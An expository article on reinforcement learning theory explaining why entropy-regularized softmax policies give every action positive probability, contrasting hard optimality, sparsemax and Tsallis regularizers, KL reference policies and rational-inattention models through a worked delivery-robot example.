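# Why soft-optimal and entropy-regularized policies forbid no action outright

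## What a reward forbids when behaviour is exactly optimal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns to act by collecting a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In classical theory, the goal is a policy that earns the most reward on average, and such a policy never takes an action worth less than the best one available. Many current methods add a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy. The resulting policies, called entropy-regularized, maximum-entropy or soft-optimal, take every available action some of the time, including very poor ones.

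If an agent maximizes reward exactly, every action that falls short of the best one has probability zero. The reward function therefore determines which actions are forbidden, meaning the agent never takes them. If the agent's objective also includes entropy, every action has a positive probability, though it may be very small, so none is forbidden in this sense.

### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that much of the literature shares. The process has a finite set of states s, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions a. A transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s, and an initial distribution gives the probability of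 each starting state. A reward function R(s,a,s′) assigns a number to every transition. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, which keeps the total finite even if the process never stops. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

Every policy has two value functions. V^π(s) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π. Q^π(s,a) is the same expectation for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The highest attainable values are V∗ and Q∗, and they satisfy the Bellman equations:

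Q∗(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ V∗(s′) ]

V∗(s) = max_a Q∗(s,a)

Here E is the average over next states. The equations have exactly one solution, so V∗ and Q∗ are unique even when many policies attain them. V∗ and Q∗ are the ordinary values, whereas the soft values introduced below also count entropy.

### Forbidden actions

The gap of an action is how far its value falls short of the best action's, Δ(s,a) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s,a). The gap is never negative, and an action is optimal when its gap is zero. An action with a positive gap is forbidden, meaning that no policy that is optimal from every state takes it with positive probability.

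The proof is short. Suppose that a policy π takes action b in state s with probability p, and that b has a gap Δ above zero. The value of π in s is the average of Q^π(s,a) over the actions, weighted by their probabilities. Nothing the agent does after its first action can beat optimal play, so Q^π(s,a) is at most Q∗(s,a) for every action. The other actions together contribute at most (1 − p)V∗(s), and b contributes at most p(V∗(s) − Δ). Adding the two gives

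V^π(s) ≤ V∗(s) − pΔ.

If p is above zero, the policy's expected return from s is lower than it could be, so the policy is not optimal. This holds however small p is. Even a probability of one in a billion reduces the expected return by a billionth of the gap.

An exactly optimal policy can be random only when actions tie for the maximum value. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2019) points out that if two actions tie, the agent can divide its choices between them in any proportion, or ignore one altogether, and remain optimal. An action that one optimal policy never takes is therefore not necessarily forbidden, because another optimal policy may take it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls an optimal policy "maximally supportive"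 if it takes all optimal actions with positive probability. The actions such a policy never takes in a state are exactly those the reward forbids there.

Many authors define an optimal policy as one that maximizes expected reward from the initial distribution. The loss pΔ lowers that expected reward only if the agent has some chance of reaching s. A warehouse robot whose best route never passes the loading dock could therefore have a policy that would drive it off the edge of the dock, without lowering its expected reward. Skalse and Abate note this problem and define optimality by the actions in every state, visited or not. A list of prohibitions requires this stricter definition, so "hard-optimal" will mean optimal from every state, with no entropy term in the objective.

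An observer cannot tell from an optimal policy's trajectories whether it follows this convention, because they contain no information about its choices in states it does not visit. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in those states can therefore vary greatly, though not arbitrarily, without changing the observed behaviour. If the reward there became high enough, the optimal policy would start visiting them.

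### A delivery robot with three routes

A single decision shows what this definition of a prohibition captures and what it loses. A delivery robot can take the road, which is worth 10, a detour, which is worth 9, or a path across a flower bed, which is worth 5. The episode ends with the delivery, so there is no future reward to add and these numbers are the values Q∗. The largest is V∗ = 10, so the gaps are 0 for the road, 1 for the detour and 5 for the flower bed.

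A hard-optimal robot always takes the road. It never crosses the flower bed, which is presumably what its designer wanted, but it also never takes the detour, which harms nobody and is only slightly slower. Both are equally forbidden. The robot's behaviour stays the same if the designer lowers the value of the flower bed to −1,000 or raises the value of the detour to 9.99. At exactly 10, the prohibition on the detour disappears entirely, and the robot may take it any share of the time.

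Only the sign of the gap between two actions' values matters when behaviour is exactly optimal. The size of a reward still matters earlier in a longer task, where it enters Q∗ through averages over uncertain next states. But once the values in a given state are settled, hard-optimal behaviour there depends only on which action ranks first. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, an axiomatic study of random choice, excludes the hard Bellman equation for this reason. One of the axioms requires a better action to have a higher probability than a worse one, and the hard rule violates it by giving every suboptimal action probability zero, even when some are better than others. A list of constraints read off a reward in this way therefore mixes serious prohibitions with trivial ones and doesn't show how severe each one is.

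### Adding entropy to the objective

The Shannon entropy of a policy in a state measures how spread out its choices are:

H(π(·|s)) = − Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With natural logarithms it is zero when the agent always does the same thing, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when the agent picks uniformly among n actions. For the robot's three routes the maximum is log 3, about 1.10. The entropy-regularized objective pays the agent for entropy at every step, on top of the reward:

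J_τ(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + τ H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

The weight τ, called the temperature, is a positive number that sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. (Some papers write it as α, λ or 1/β.) Because τ is in units of reward, its size matters only relative to the size of the rewards. Pitis points out that multiplying all rewards and the temperature by the same constant leaves the policy unchanged. A robot with values 10, 9 and 5 at temperature 1 behaves the same as one with values 100, 90 and 50 at temperature 10. For a hard-optimal robot, rescaling the rewards alone would leave behaviour unchanged.

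A soft-optimal policy is one that maximizes this objective. Its values obey the soft Bellman equation, stated here in two lines to match the ordinary version:

Q_soft(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ V_soft(s′) ]

V_soft(s) = τ log Σ_a exp( Q_soft(s,a) / τ )

The policy itself follows from them by the softmax formula:

π(a|s) = exp( ( Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s) ) / τ )

The first line has the same form as before. In the second, a smooth function replaces the maximum. It exceeds the largest Q_soft by at most τ log n, so the two are nearly the same at low temperatures. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) recovers the ordinary equation as τ goes to zero. At any temperature above zero, the exponential is positive for every action with a finite value. The policy therefore has full support, meaning that no available action has probability zero. *Deep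 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, likewise states that better actions receive exponentially larger probability, but the probability of suboptimal ones does not drop to zero unless the temperature does.

For the robot at temperature 1, the softmax formula gives the following figures.

| Route | Value | Gap | Hard-optimal probability | Soft-optimal probability (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
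| Road | 10 | 0 | 100% | 72.7% |
| Detour | 9 | 1 | 0% | 26.8% |
| Flower bed | 5 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% |

The robot now crosses the flower bed about once in two hundred deliveries, because mixing its routes scores better on the new objective. Its expected reward of 9.71 plus its entropy of 0.61 gives 10.32, against exactly 10 for a robot that always takes the road. The size of the reward gap between the detour and the flower bed now also affects the robot's behaviour, making the detour about 55 times as likely. Whether crossing the flower bed half a percent of the time is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Li and colleagues object that a softmax policy gives non-negligible probability to all actions, even terrible ones, and may therefore be unsafe.

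These formulas were developed over several decades. Pitis traces the softmax choice rule to Luce's 1959 work on modelling human choice, and finds an early version of the soft Bellman equation in a 1987 econometrics paper by Rust. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied maximum entropy to inferring a reward from observed behaviour. Its treatment was exact for deterministic environments and approximate where transitions are random. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) followed with the causal form of the principle, which gives the objective above its name, "maximal causal entropy". In 2017, Haarnoja and colleagues turned the soft equations into soft Q-learning, a learning algorithm for neural networks. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the agent's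 aim as "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". The follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), describes the maximum-entropy objective as a generalization of the ordinary one, which is the special case where the temperature is zero.

### Boltzmann choice over ordinary values

The softmax formula can also use the ordinary values Q∗ in the exponent, which generally gives a different policy from the soft-optimal one, which uses Q_soft. Any policy that picks actions with probability proportional to exp(value/τ) is Boltzmann-rational, named after the distribution of the same form in physics. Skalse and Abate reserve the name for the version with ordinary values, a common model of a person who knows what is best but makes mistakes, more often when the mistakes lose little value. Both policies give every action a positive probability, and they coincide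 for the delivery robot because it makes only one decision, with nothing after it.

Boltzmann choice over ordinary values differs from soft-optimal behaviour when a problem has more than one step. Boltzmann choice adds randomness only to the current step, whereas a soft-optimal agent also prefers to reach states where it will have several good options, because it expects to receive an entropy bonus there.

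Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. One road out of A leads straight to B without branching (path 3). The other leads to a fork, where paths 1 and 2 separate. Suppose each path has reward r and there is no discounting. The ordinary value of either road out of A is r, so a Boltzmann-rational traveller takes each road half the time and chooses evenly again at the fork. Path 3 gets 50% of the trips, and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. For a soft-optimal traveller, the fork is worth r + τ log 2, where τ is the temperature and log 2 is the entropy of an even choice between two roads. This traveller therefore takes the road to the fork twice as often as the other road, and each path gets a third of the trips. The temperature cancels out, so the gap between 50% and a third for path 3 does not shrink as the travellers get closer to exactly optimal.

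The same paper compares both kinds of model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, with 7,403 trips held back for testing. The path predicted by the maximum-entropy model matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route in 53.0% of the test trips, compared with 50.4% for the most likely path under the model with ordinary values. This modest advantage may not be due to future entropy alone, because Ziebart and colleagues fitted the maximum-entropy model to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, instead of all possible ones, to speed up the fitting.

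Designers of planning software can choose between soft and ordinary values. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) compares a planner that backs up soft values through its search tree with a new one that explores by the same softmax formula but backs up ordinary values. Given enough search, the new planner recommends the reward-maximizing action at any temperature, while the soft-value planner is guaranteed to do so only if the temperature is low enough.

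## Why Shannon entropy leaves every action possible, and which regularizers do not

Soft-optimal policies give every action a positive probability because of how Shannon entropy behaves near probability zero. This can be shown for a single decision, and the argument carries over to longer tasks. Other measures of randomness behave differently near zero, and some of them allow an agent to give its worst actions zero probability.

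### The softmax formula in a single state

Suppose an agent has a finite set of actions with finite values Q(a), and takes action a with probability p(a). It chooses the probabilities to maximize

Σ_a p(a) Q(a) − τ Σ_a p(a) log p(a)

subject to the condition that they add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier handles this condition by putting a price μ on probability. The agent pays μ for each unit of probability it gives to an action, and at the right price it uses exactly one unit in total. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

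Q(a) + τ ( −log p(a) − 1 ) = μ

The left-hand side is the amount that a little more probability on action a would add to the objective, per unit of probability. It consists of the action's value plus τ times the marginal gain in entropy. Solving for p(a) gives a constant times exp(Q(a)/τ), and because the probabilities add up to 1,

p(a) = exp( Q(a)/τ ) / Σ_b exp( Q(b)/τ )

At the delivery robot's probabilities for temperature 1, the road has a value of 10 and a marginal entropy gain of −0.68, while the flower bed has a value of 5 and a gain of 4.32. Value and gain add up to 9.32 for each of these routes and for the detour. Because entropy is strictly concave, these equal sums mean that any other choice of probabilities would do worse.

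The term −log p − 1 keeps the probability of the flower-bed action above zero. It equals 3.6 when p is 1%, 12.8 when p is one in a million, and 229 when p is 10^−100, and it grows without limit as p falls to zero. The reward lost per unit of probability is the gap Δ, however small p is. Any action with a finite gap is therefore worth taking with some small enough probability.

Suppose the robot never crosses the flower bed and divides its trips between the other two routes in the best proportion, 73.1% to 26.9%. It then moves one trip in a thousand from the road to the flower bed. Its expected reward falls by 0.005, but its entropy rises by about 0.0076, so the sum of the two increases. If crossing the flower bed were worth −1,000, one trip in a thousand would be far too many, and the best share would be about 10^−439, which is negligible in practice but still greater than zero.

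### Longer tasks and a lower limit on every probability

In a task with many steps, the agent solves the same problem in each state, with Q_soft(s,a) in place of Q(a). The argument holds if these soft values are finite. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the discounted reward from any state lies between r_min/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). The entropy bonuses are never negative and add at most τ log|A| per step, where |A| is the number of actions, or τ log|A|/(1 − γ) in total. Pitis shows that the soft Bellman equation then has exactly one finite solution, because applying it to two different guesses at the values multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ.

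Finite values also give a floor under every probability. The sum in the softmax formula has |A| terms, and none exceeds the term for the best action, so

π(a|s) ≥ exp( −range/τ ) / |A|

where the range is the highest Q_soft in the state minus the lowest. The robot has a range of 5 and three routes, which gives a floor of 0.22% at temperature 1. Its actual rate of crossing the flower bed is 0.49%.

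Combining this with the limits on the soft values gives a floor that depends only on the rewards, the discount factor, the temperature and the number of actions:

π(a|s) ≥ exp( −(r_max − r_min) / (τ(1 − γ)) ) · |A|^(−1/(1 − γ))

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, three actions and a temperature of 1, the lower bound on an action's probability is about 8 in 10 billion. This worst-case bound is usually much too low, but it holds for every action in every state.

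### The slope at zero

Li and colleagues worked out which other bonuses for randomness have the same effect. In their framework, an agent that takes an action with probability x earns a bonus τφ(x) on top of the reward, where τ now weights the regularizer that φ defines. Shannon entropy corresponds to φ(x) = −log x. Li and colleagues require φ to be differentiable, never to increase with x, and to equal zero at x = 1, so that a deterministic policy earns no bonus. They also require f(x) = xφ(x), an action's contribution to the average bonus, to be strictly concave.

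The condition for the best policy has the same form as before. For every action that the agent takes, the value plus τ times the slope of f must equal the price of probability in that state:

Q(s,a) + τ f′( π(a|s) ) = μ(s)

Here Q(s,a) includes future bonuses, as Q_soft does for Shannon entropy. An action can also have probability zero, and then the left-hand side only has to be no greater than μ(s), since even the first sliver of probability is not worth its price. The agent therefore drops every action with

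Q(s,a) ≤ μ(s) − τ f′(0)

and takes every action above this threshold. If the slope f′(0) is infinite, the threshold is minus infinity and no action with a finite value can fall below it. This is the theorem of Li and colleagues that rules out zeros. If the slope is finite, the threshold is an ordinary number, and poor enough actions get a probability of exactly zero.

Even with a finite slope, the policy can give every action a positive probability when the weight τ is large. The policy approaches an even spread over all actions as τ grows, because the bonus outweighs the reward, and keeps only the best actions as τ shrinks to zero.

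Tsallis entropy is a family that the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988. Some of its members leave every action possible, and others can give an action zero probability. The family has an index q and a positive scale factor k, and with k = 1 it becomes Shannon entropy as q approaches 1.

| Regularizer | φ(x) | Slope of xφ(x) | Slope at zero | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | −log x | −log x − 1 | infinite | never |
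| Tsallis, 0 < q < 1 | k(x^(q−1) − 1)/(1 − q) | k(q x^(q−1) − 1)/(1 − q) | infinite | never |
| Tsallis, q > 1 | k(1 − x^(q−1))/(q − 1) | k(1 − q x^(q−1))/(q − 1) | k/(q − 1) | if τ is small enough |

Li and colleagues found further regularizers with a finite slope, among them cos(πx/2) and e − e^x. They also showed that adding any positive amount of Shannon entropy to such a regularizer makes the slope infinite again, so a designer who wants some actions to have exactly zero probability can't include even a small Shannon bonus.

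An infinite slope keeps every probability above zero but does not determine how small the probabilities become. With Tsallis entropy at q = ½, k = 1 and weight 1, the robot takes the road 75.7% of the time, the detour 21.6% and the flower bed 2.6%, about five times its rate under Shannon entropy. The difference is much larger for large gaps, because the probability falls as the inverse square of the gap instead of exponentially. If the flower bed were worth −1,000, this robot would still cross it about once in a million deliveries.

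In *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) deliberately choose this kind of regularizer for policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by adjusting its parameters in small steps. They require the infinite slope because exact zeros would make the policy a non-smooth function of its parameters. For Tsallis entropy with q below 1, they prove that the number of samples needed to find a good policy grows only polynomially with the parameters of the problem. Their bound for softmax with Shannon entropy grows exponentially, because it depends on the probability of the least likely action, which can be exponentially small under softmax. Keeping poor actions reasonably likely helps these methods learn, but a designer who wants to prevent such actions needs their probability to be zero.

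### Sparsemax and the delivery robot

The standard example of a regularizer that produces zeros is Tsallis entropy with q = 2 and k = ½, so that φ(x) = ½(1 − x). Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, showed that the optimal policy is then

π(a|s) = max( Q(s,a)/τ − c(s), 0 )

where the number c(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This rule has the name sparsemax. To find which actions survive, Lee and colleagues rank them by value. The i-th best gets a positive probability only if τ + i·Q_(i) exceeds the sum of the i highest values, where Q_(i) is the i-th highest. In other words, add up how far the action falls short of each better action. It survives if τ is larger than the total.

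The detour is worth 1 less than the road, so it gets positive probability only when τ is above 1. The flower bed is worth 5 less than the road and 4 less than the detour, so it gets positive probability only when τ is above 5 + 4 = 9. When τ is 2, c is 4.25. The road's probability is then 10/2 − 4.25 = 0.75 and the detour's is 9/2 − 4.25 = 0.25. The flower bed's probability is zero because 5/2 − 4.25 = −1.75 is negative. The robot would also ignore any extra route worth less than 2 × 4.25 = 8.5.

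| Weight τ | Softmax: road / detour / flower bed | Sparsemax: road / detour / flower bed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% / 26.8% / 0.5% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 2 | 59.2% / 35.9% / 4.9% | 75% / 25% / 0% |
| 9 | 40.5% / 36.2% / 23.2% | 55.6% / 44.4% / 0% |
| 20 | 36.6% / 34.8% / 28.5% | 43.3% / 38.3% / 18.3% |

The same weight τ does not create the same pressure towards randomness in both columns, because with three routes the Shannon bonus can reach 1.10τ and the sparsemax bonus only τ/3. Even so, at weights between 1 and 9, sparsemax distinguishes the detour from the flower bed, which hard optimality could not do. If the road is blocked, the robot already has an alternative that is not terrible. Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues both wanted policies of this kind.

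Whether sparsemax forbids the flower bed depends on which other routes exist. If the detour closes, only the flower bed's gap of 5 to the road matters, so the robot starts crossing the flower bed at weights above 5 instead of 9. At weight 6, the robot never crosses the flower bed while the detour is open, but crosses it on 8% of trips once the detour closes. Under softmax, the odds between the road and the flower bed stay the same whatever other routes are available. Pitis uses this property in deriving the softmax rule from axioms.

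Sparse regularizers also limit how much reward the agent gives up. Lee and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy earns at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ) less than a hard-optimal one, and a sparsemax policy at most τ(|A| − 1)/(2|A|(1 − γ)) less. With a thousand actions, the first limit is 6.9τ/(1 − γ) and the second just under 0.5τ/(1 − γ). The first limit grows without bound as the number of actions increases, because small probabilities on poor actions add up. Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, call this growth the main drawback of softmax.

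### Experiments with sparse regularizers

Lee and colleagues compared sparsemax and softmax policies on a simulated unicycle with 25 possible actions. As they raised the weight from 0.1 to 100, the share of actions with positive probability rose from 24% to 99% under sparsemax and from 79% to 100% under softmax. In theory, the softmax share should have been 100% throughout. The shortfall probably comes from rounding or from a cut-off in the counting, since at low weights the smallest probabilities can be too small for a computer to tell from zero.

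They then tested 28 learning algorithms on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and reaching a target. All but one combined an exploration method, a value-update rule and a weight. On the pendulum, four of the five best algorithms explored with sparsemax. On the reaching task, sparsemax exploration slightly outperformed a method that usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. No algorithm with softmax exploration made the top five on that task.

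Li and colleagues later compared Shannon entropy with three sparse regularizers on four Atari games, and Shannon entropy did worst on every game except Breakout. On four simulated control tasks, Tsallis entropy with q = 2 did consistently better than Shannon entropy at the same weight, while the cosine regularizer was too unstable to use.

These results date from 2017 and 2019 and come from small tasks, with only three or four runs per setting in the control experiments. Comparing regularizers at equal weights also favours the one with the smaller bonus if less randomness suits the task. Most importantly for prohibitions, the experiments measured scores and learning speed, so they do not show whether sparse policies cause less harm.

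*Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* (2025) applies sparse policies to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview, describes how increasing the index q moves a policy from full support at 1 to nearly greedy choice at large values. In its example with seven options, softmax gives all seven a nonzero probability, while an index of 1.5 leaves only three with nonzero probability and sparsemax leaves two.

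### What full support depends on

Besides the infinite slope, the argument for Shannon entropy assumes, among other things, that the soft values are finite. A reward of minus infinity makes an action's exponential zero, so the policy never takes it. Even finite rewards do not guarantee finite soft values. Pitis gives an example with one state and two actions, each with its own discount factor. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of everything that follows. The risky one gives a reward of −25 and doubles that weight. A hard-optimal agent always takes the safe action and has a value of 20. A soft-optimal agent would have to take the risky action some of the time, and at temperatures above about 2.6 the repeated doubling leaves the soft Bellman equation with no finite solution. Ordinary discounting, with every factor below 1, avoids this.

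The softmax formula also gives positive probability only to the actions available to the agent. If a designer removes the flower bed from the robot's options, the robot chooses it with probability zero at every temperature, whatever the reward.

A reference policy can have the same effect. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalize departures from an earlier version of the model instead of rewarding entropy. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ), where π_ref is the reference policy. The optimal policy is then

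π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s,a)/τ )

with Q(s,a) now counting future penalties. Shannon entropy is the special case in which the reference picks evenly among all actions. If the reference gives an action even a tiny probability, the agent takes it with positive probability too. If the reference never takes it, neither does the agent, however valuable the action is. A robot whose reference policy avoids the flower bed takes the road 73.1% of the time at temperature 1, the detour 26.9%, and the flower bed never.

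This exclusion remains as the temperature falls to zero. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) show in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the soft values then approach the best values an agent can achieve using only actions to which the reference policy gives positive probability. These may be lower than the best values achievable overall.

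The set of actions must also be finite. The floor derived earlier has |A| in the denominator, so it falls to zero as the number of actions grows. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, softmax gives a probability density, which can be positive everywhere even though each exact angle has probability zero.

Jhaveri and colleagues give an extreme case in which an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and the reward is 1 for exactly ½ and 0 otherwise. The soft-optimal policy stays uniform at every temperature, so the agent picks the only good action with probability zero. In continuous settings, prohibitions and permissions must therefore apply to ranges of actions rather than single points.

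### Zeros under a cost of attention

Economists have studied a penalty that resembles Shannon entropy but gives some actions zero probability. In the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, a person does not know the state of the world but can learn about it, subject to a penalty. The penalty is τ times the mutual information between the state and the action, which measures how much the person's choices vary with the state. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) shows that people who behave optimally under this penalty consider only some of the available actions and never choose the rest.

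The choice rule resembles softmax with a reference policy. An earlier version of the article, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), credits Matějka and McKay (2015) with the formula

P(a|ω) = P(a) exp( u(a,ω)/τ ) / Σ_b P(b) exp( u(b,ω)/τ )

where ω is the state, u(a,ω) is the payoff and P(a) is the overall probability of action a, averaged over states. The overall probabilities take the place of the reference policy, but now they come from the person's own behaviour. The marginal cost of taking action a more often in state ω is τ log( P(a|ω)/P(a) ). If the person stops taking the action in every state, both probabilities go to zero together and their ratio can stay finite. The infinite slope disappears, and with it the argument against zeros. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) describes an option with P(a) = 0 as having an effective payoff of minus infinity.

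The formula alone can't determine which actions drop out, because always choosing the same action satisfies it too, whichever action that is. Caplin and colleagues supply the missing condition. Write μ(ω) for the prior probability of each state. A policy is optimal if it follows the formula and, for every action,

Σ_ω μ(ω) exp( u(a,ω)/τ ) / Σ_b P(b) exp( u(b,ω)/τ ) ≤ 1

with equality for the actions the person takes. They explain it through a standard algorithm for the problem, which starts from a guess at P(a) and repeatedly multiplies it by the left-hand side. If the multiplier settles below 1, the probability shrinks to nothing.

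For example, the delivery robot might choose between a flower bed that is always worth 5 and a road that is worth 10 when dry and 0 when flooded. Checking the road takes attention. The condition implies that checking isn't worth the effort, and the robot always takes the road, if the chance of a flood is at most 1/(1 + exp(5/τ)). That limit is 0.67% when τ is 1 and 26.9% when τ is 5. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) likewise finds, in a two-action example with symmetric payoffs, that an action drops out sooner when attention is penalized more heavily.

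With more options, the penalty on attention has a less regular effect. Caplin and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option and several risky ones in which people consider the safe option when the penalty is very low or very high, but not in between. Under sparsemax, by contrast, raising the regularization weight can add actions but never remove them, as long as the action values stay fixed.

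Models of this type do not always assign zero probabilities. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) assumes that people are also unsure about the characteristics of what they are choosing. Every characteristic then keeps a positive probability, so people sometimes end up with inferior outcomes they did not deliberately choose.

Mutual information can rule out an action only in all states at once. The formula gives an action zero probability in every state if P(a) is zero, and positive probability in every state otherwise. Suppose the road floods on one day in ten and τ is 1. The robot now attends to the weather and crosses the flower bed on 9.5% of its trips, mostly when the road is flooded. But it also crosses on 0.07% of dry days, when it has misjudged the weather. Mutual information can therefore stop the robot from ever crossing the flower bed, but it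 can't rule out crossing on dry days alone.

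## What a small positive probability says about the agent

At temperature 1, the delivery robot crosses the flower bed about once in two hundred trips. The softmax formula gives this rate but not the reason for it. The robot may value having the flower bed as an option, it may misjudge the route, or it may still be learning what the route is worth. The 0.5% may also reflect an observer's uncertainty about a robot that never crosses. The correct explanation determines whether a rare action is permitted, a mistake, or merely not ruled out.

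### An agent that values having a choice

Taken literally, the entropy-regularized objective rewards an agent for being random. This conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Under the theory's independence axiom, a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. The robot's mixture of routes averages 9.71, but its soft value is 10.32 because the objective adds a bonus for entropy.

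Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. Whether the road floods is a matter of chance imposed on the robot, so the independence axiom applies. When the robot picks a route, it keeps the ability to do otherwise, and Pitis allows that ability to have value. If someone else assigned the routes by a lottery with the same odds, the robot's position would be worth 9.71. The remaining 0.61, which is τ times the entropy, is the value added by the robot's ability to choose.

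Two pairs of axioms then determine the formula. The first pair, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ratio of two actions' probabilities to depend only on the difference between their values. It also requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed from the menu. The second pair, monotonicity, requires that a better action have a strictly higher probability and that improving an action never lower the value of the menu.

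Full support comes from the first half of each pair. Write ψ(d) for the ratio of two actions' probabilities when the first is worth d more than the second. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third equals the ratio of the first to the third, so

ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only strictly increasing solutions are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(d/τ) with τ > 0, and an exponential is never zero. At temperature τ = 1, the robot is e times as likely to take the road as the detour and e⁴ times as likely to take the detour as the flower bed, so it is e⁵ times as likely to take the road as the flower bed.

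The axioms rule out zero probabilities, so the proof can use ratios of probabilities without assuming its conclusion. Suppose that a gap of 5 were enough to stop the robot from ever crossing the flower bed, and let the value of the detour fall to 7.5, halfway between the values of the other two routes. If the robot still sometimes takes the detour, a shortfall of 2.5 reduces a probability only by some fixed factor. The flower bed is worth 2.5 less than the detour, so it must have a positive probability too. If the robot never takes the detour, two routes of different value both have probability zero, which violates monotonicity. Sparsemax can drop the flower bed and keep the detour only because it does not satisfy these axioms.

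The axioms also assign a value to each option. Removing an action of probability p lowers the value of the menu by −τ log(1 − p), which is about 0.005 for the flower bed. On this account, the robot is permitted to cross the flower bed and would give up that much reward to keep the route open, even though it almost never uses it.

Pitis takes it as a premise that choice is valuable and admits that the axioms do not explain why. He describes choosing between the soft and hard Bellman equations as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. He motivates the premise by arguing that an agent able to choose can adapt when its estimates change. This is a good reason to keep a detour available, but a weaker reason to keep an action whose value is known to be terrible.

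An entropy bonus is also consistent with motives other than a taste for choice. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies agents who maximize expected utility plus a non-linear term in their own choice probabilities, and shows that this behaviour also corresponds to a form of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. Such an agent spreads its choices as a hedge.

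### Noisy judgements and varying tastes

An agent can also produce softmax probabilities without valuing randomness at all. In a random utility model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, the agent always takes the action with the highest utility, but each utility is a fixed value plus a random term. The softmax formula follows if the random terms are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution with scale τ:

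P(noise ≤ x) = exp( −exp(−x/τ) )

In his survey *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) calls this distribution Weibull. He reports that no other independent, identically distributed noise yields the formula.

Whether every action has positive probability now depends on the range of the noise. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms can be arbitrarily large, and it exceeds a gap Δ with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)). At temperature 1, the robot therefore crosses the flower bed on 0.67% of trips when the road is the only alternative, and on 0.49% when the detour is also available. If the noise moved each value by at most 1 in either direction, the robot would never choose a route whose value was more than 2 below the best, so it would never cross the flower bed.

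Thurstone used normally distributed noise. If it has the same spread as the Gumbel noise, a route with a gap of 5 beats the road on 0.29% of trips under normal noise and 0.67% under Gumbel noise. For a gap of 20, the rates are about 1 in 10²⁸ and 2 in a billion. Data on everyday choices among reasonable options barely distinguish the two models, so a fitted rate for a terrible action depends heavily on the assumed shape of the noise.

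The random term need not represent a mistake, since McFadden allows it to represent variation in tastes as well as perceptions. If the robot's camera makes the flower bed look like a paved path, crossing it is a mistake. But if a burst pipe has made the road slow today and the model leaves out burst pipes, the flower bed may be the best route.

McFadden also points out that a person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population with fixed but different utility functions, from which an experimenter picks someone at random. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) likewise interprets a choice probability either as a share of a population or as one person's chance of choosing an option. The robot's 0.5% chance of crossing the flower bed could therefore describe a fleet of 200 robots in which one always crosses it and the other 199 never do.

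### The cost of precision

A rational agent may also fall short of the best action because its resources are limited. In *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, Braun, Ortega and colleagues start from an agent that has default choice probabilities and incurs a penalty for departing from them. They motivate the penalty with physics. Confining a gas particle to a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −log p, and any real decision-maker is a physical system that must do similar work to process information. The result is the same Kullback–Leibler penalty that language model developers use, with the default probabilities as the reference policy and τ converting information into units of utility.

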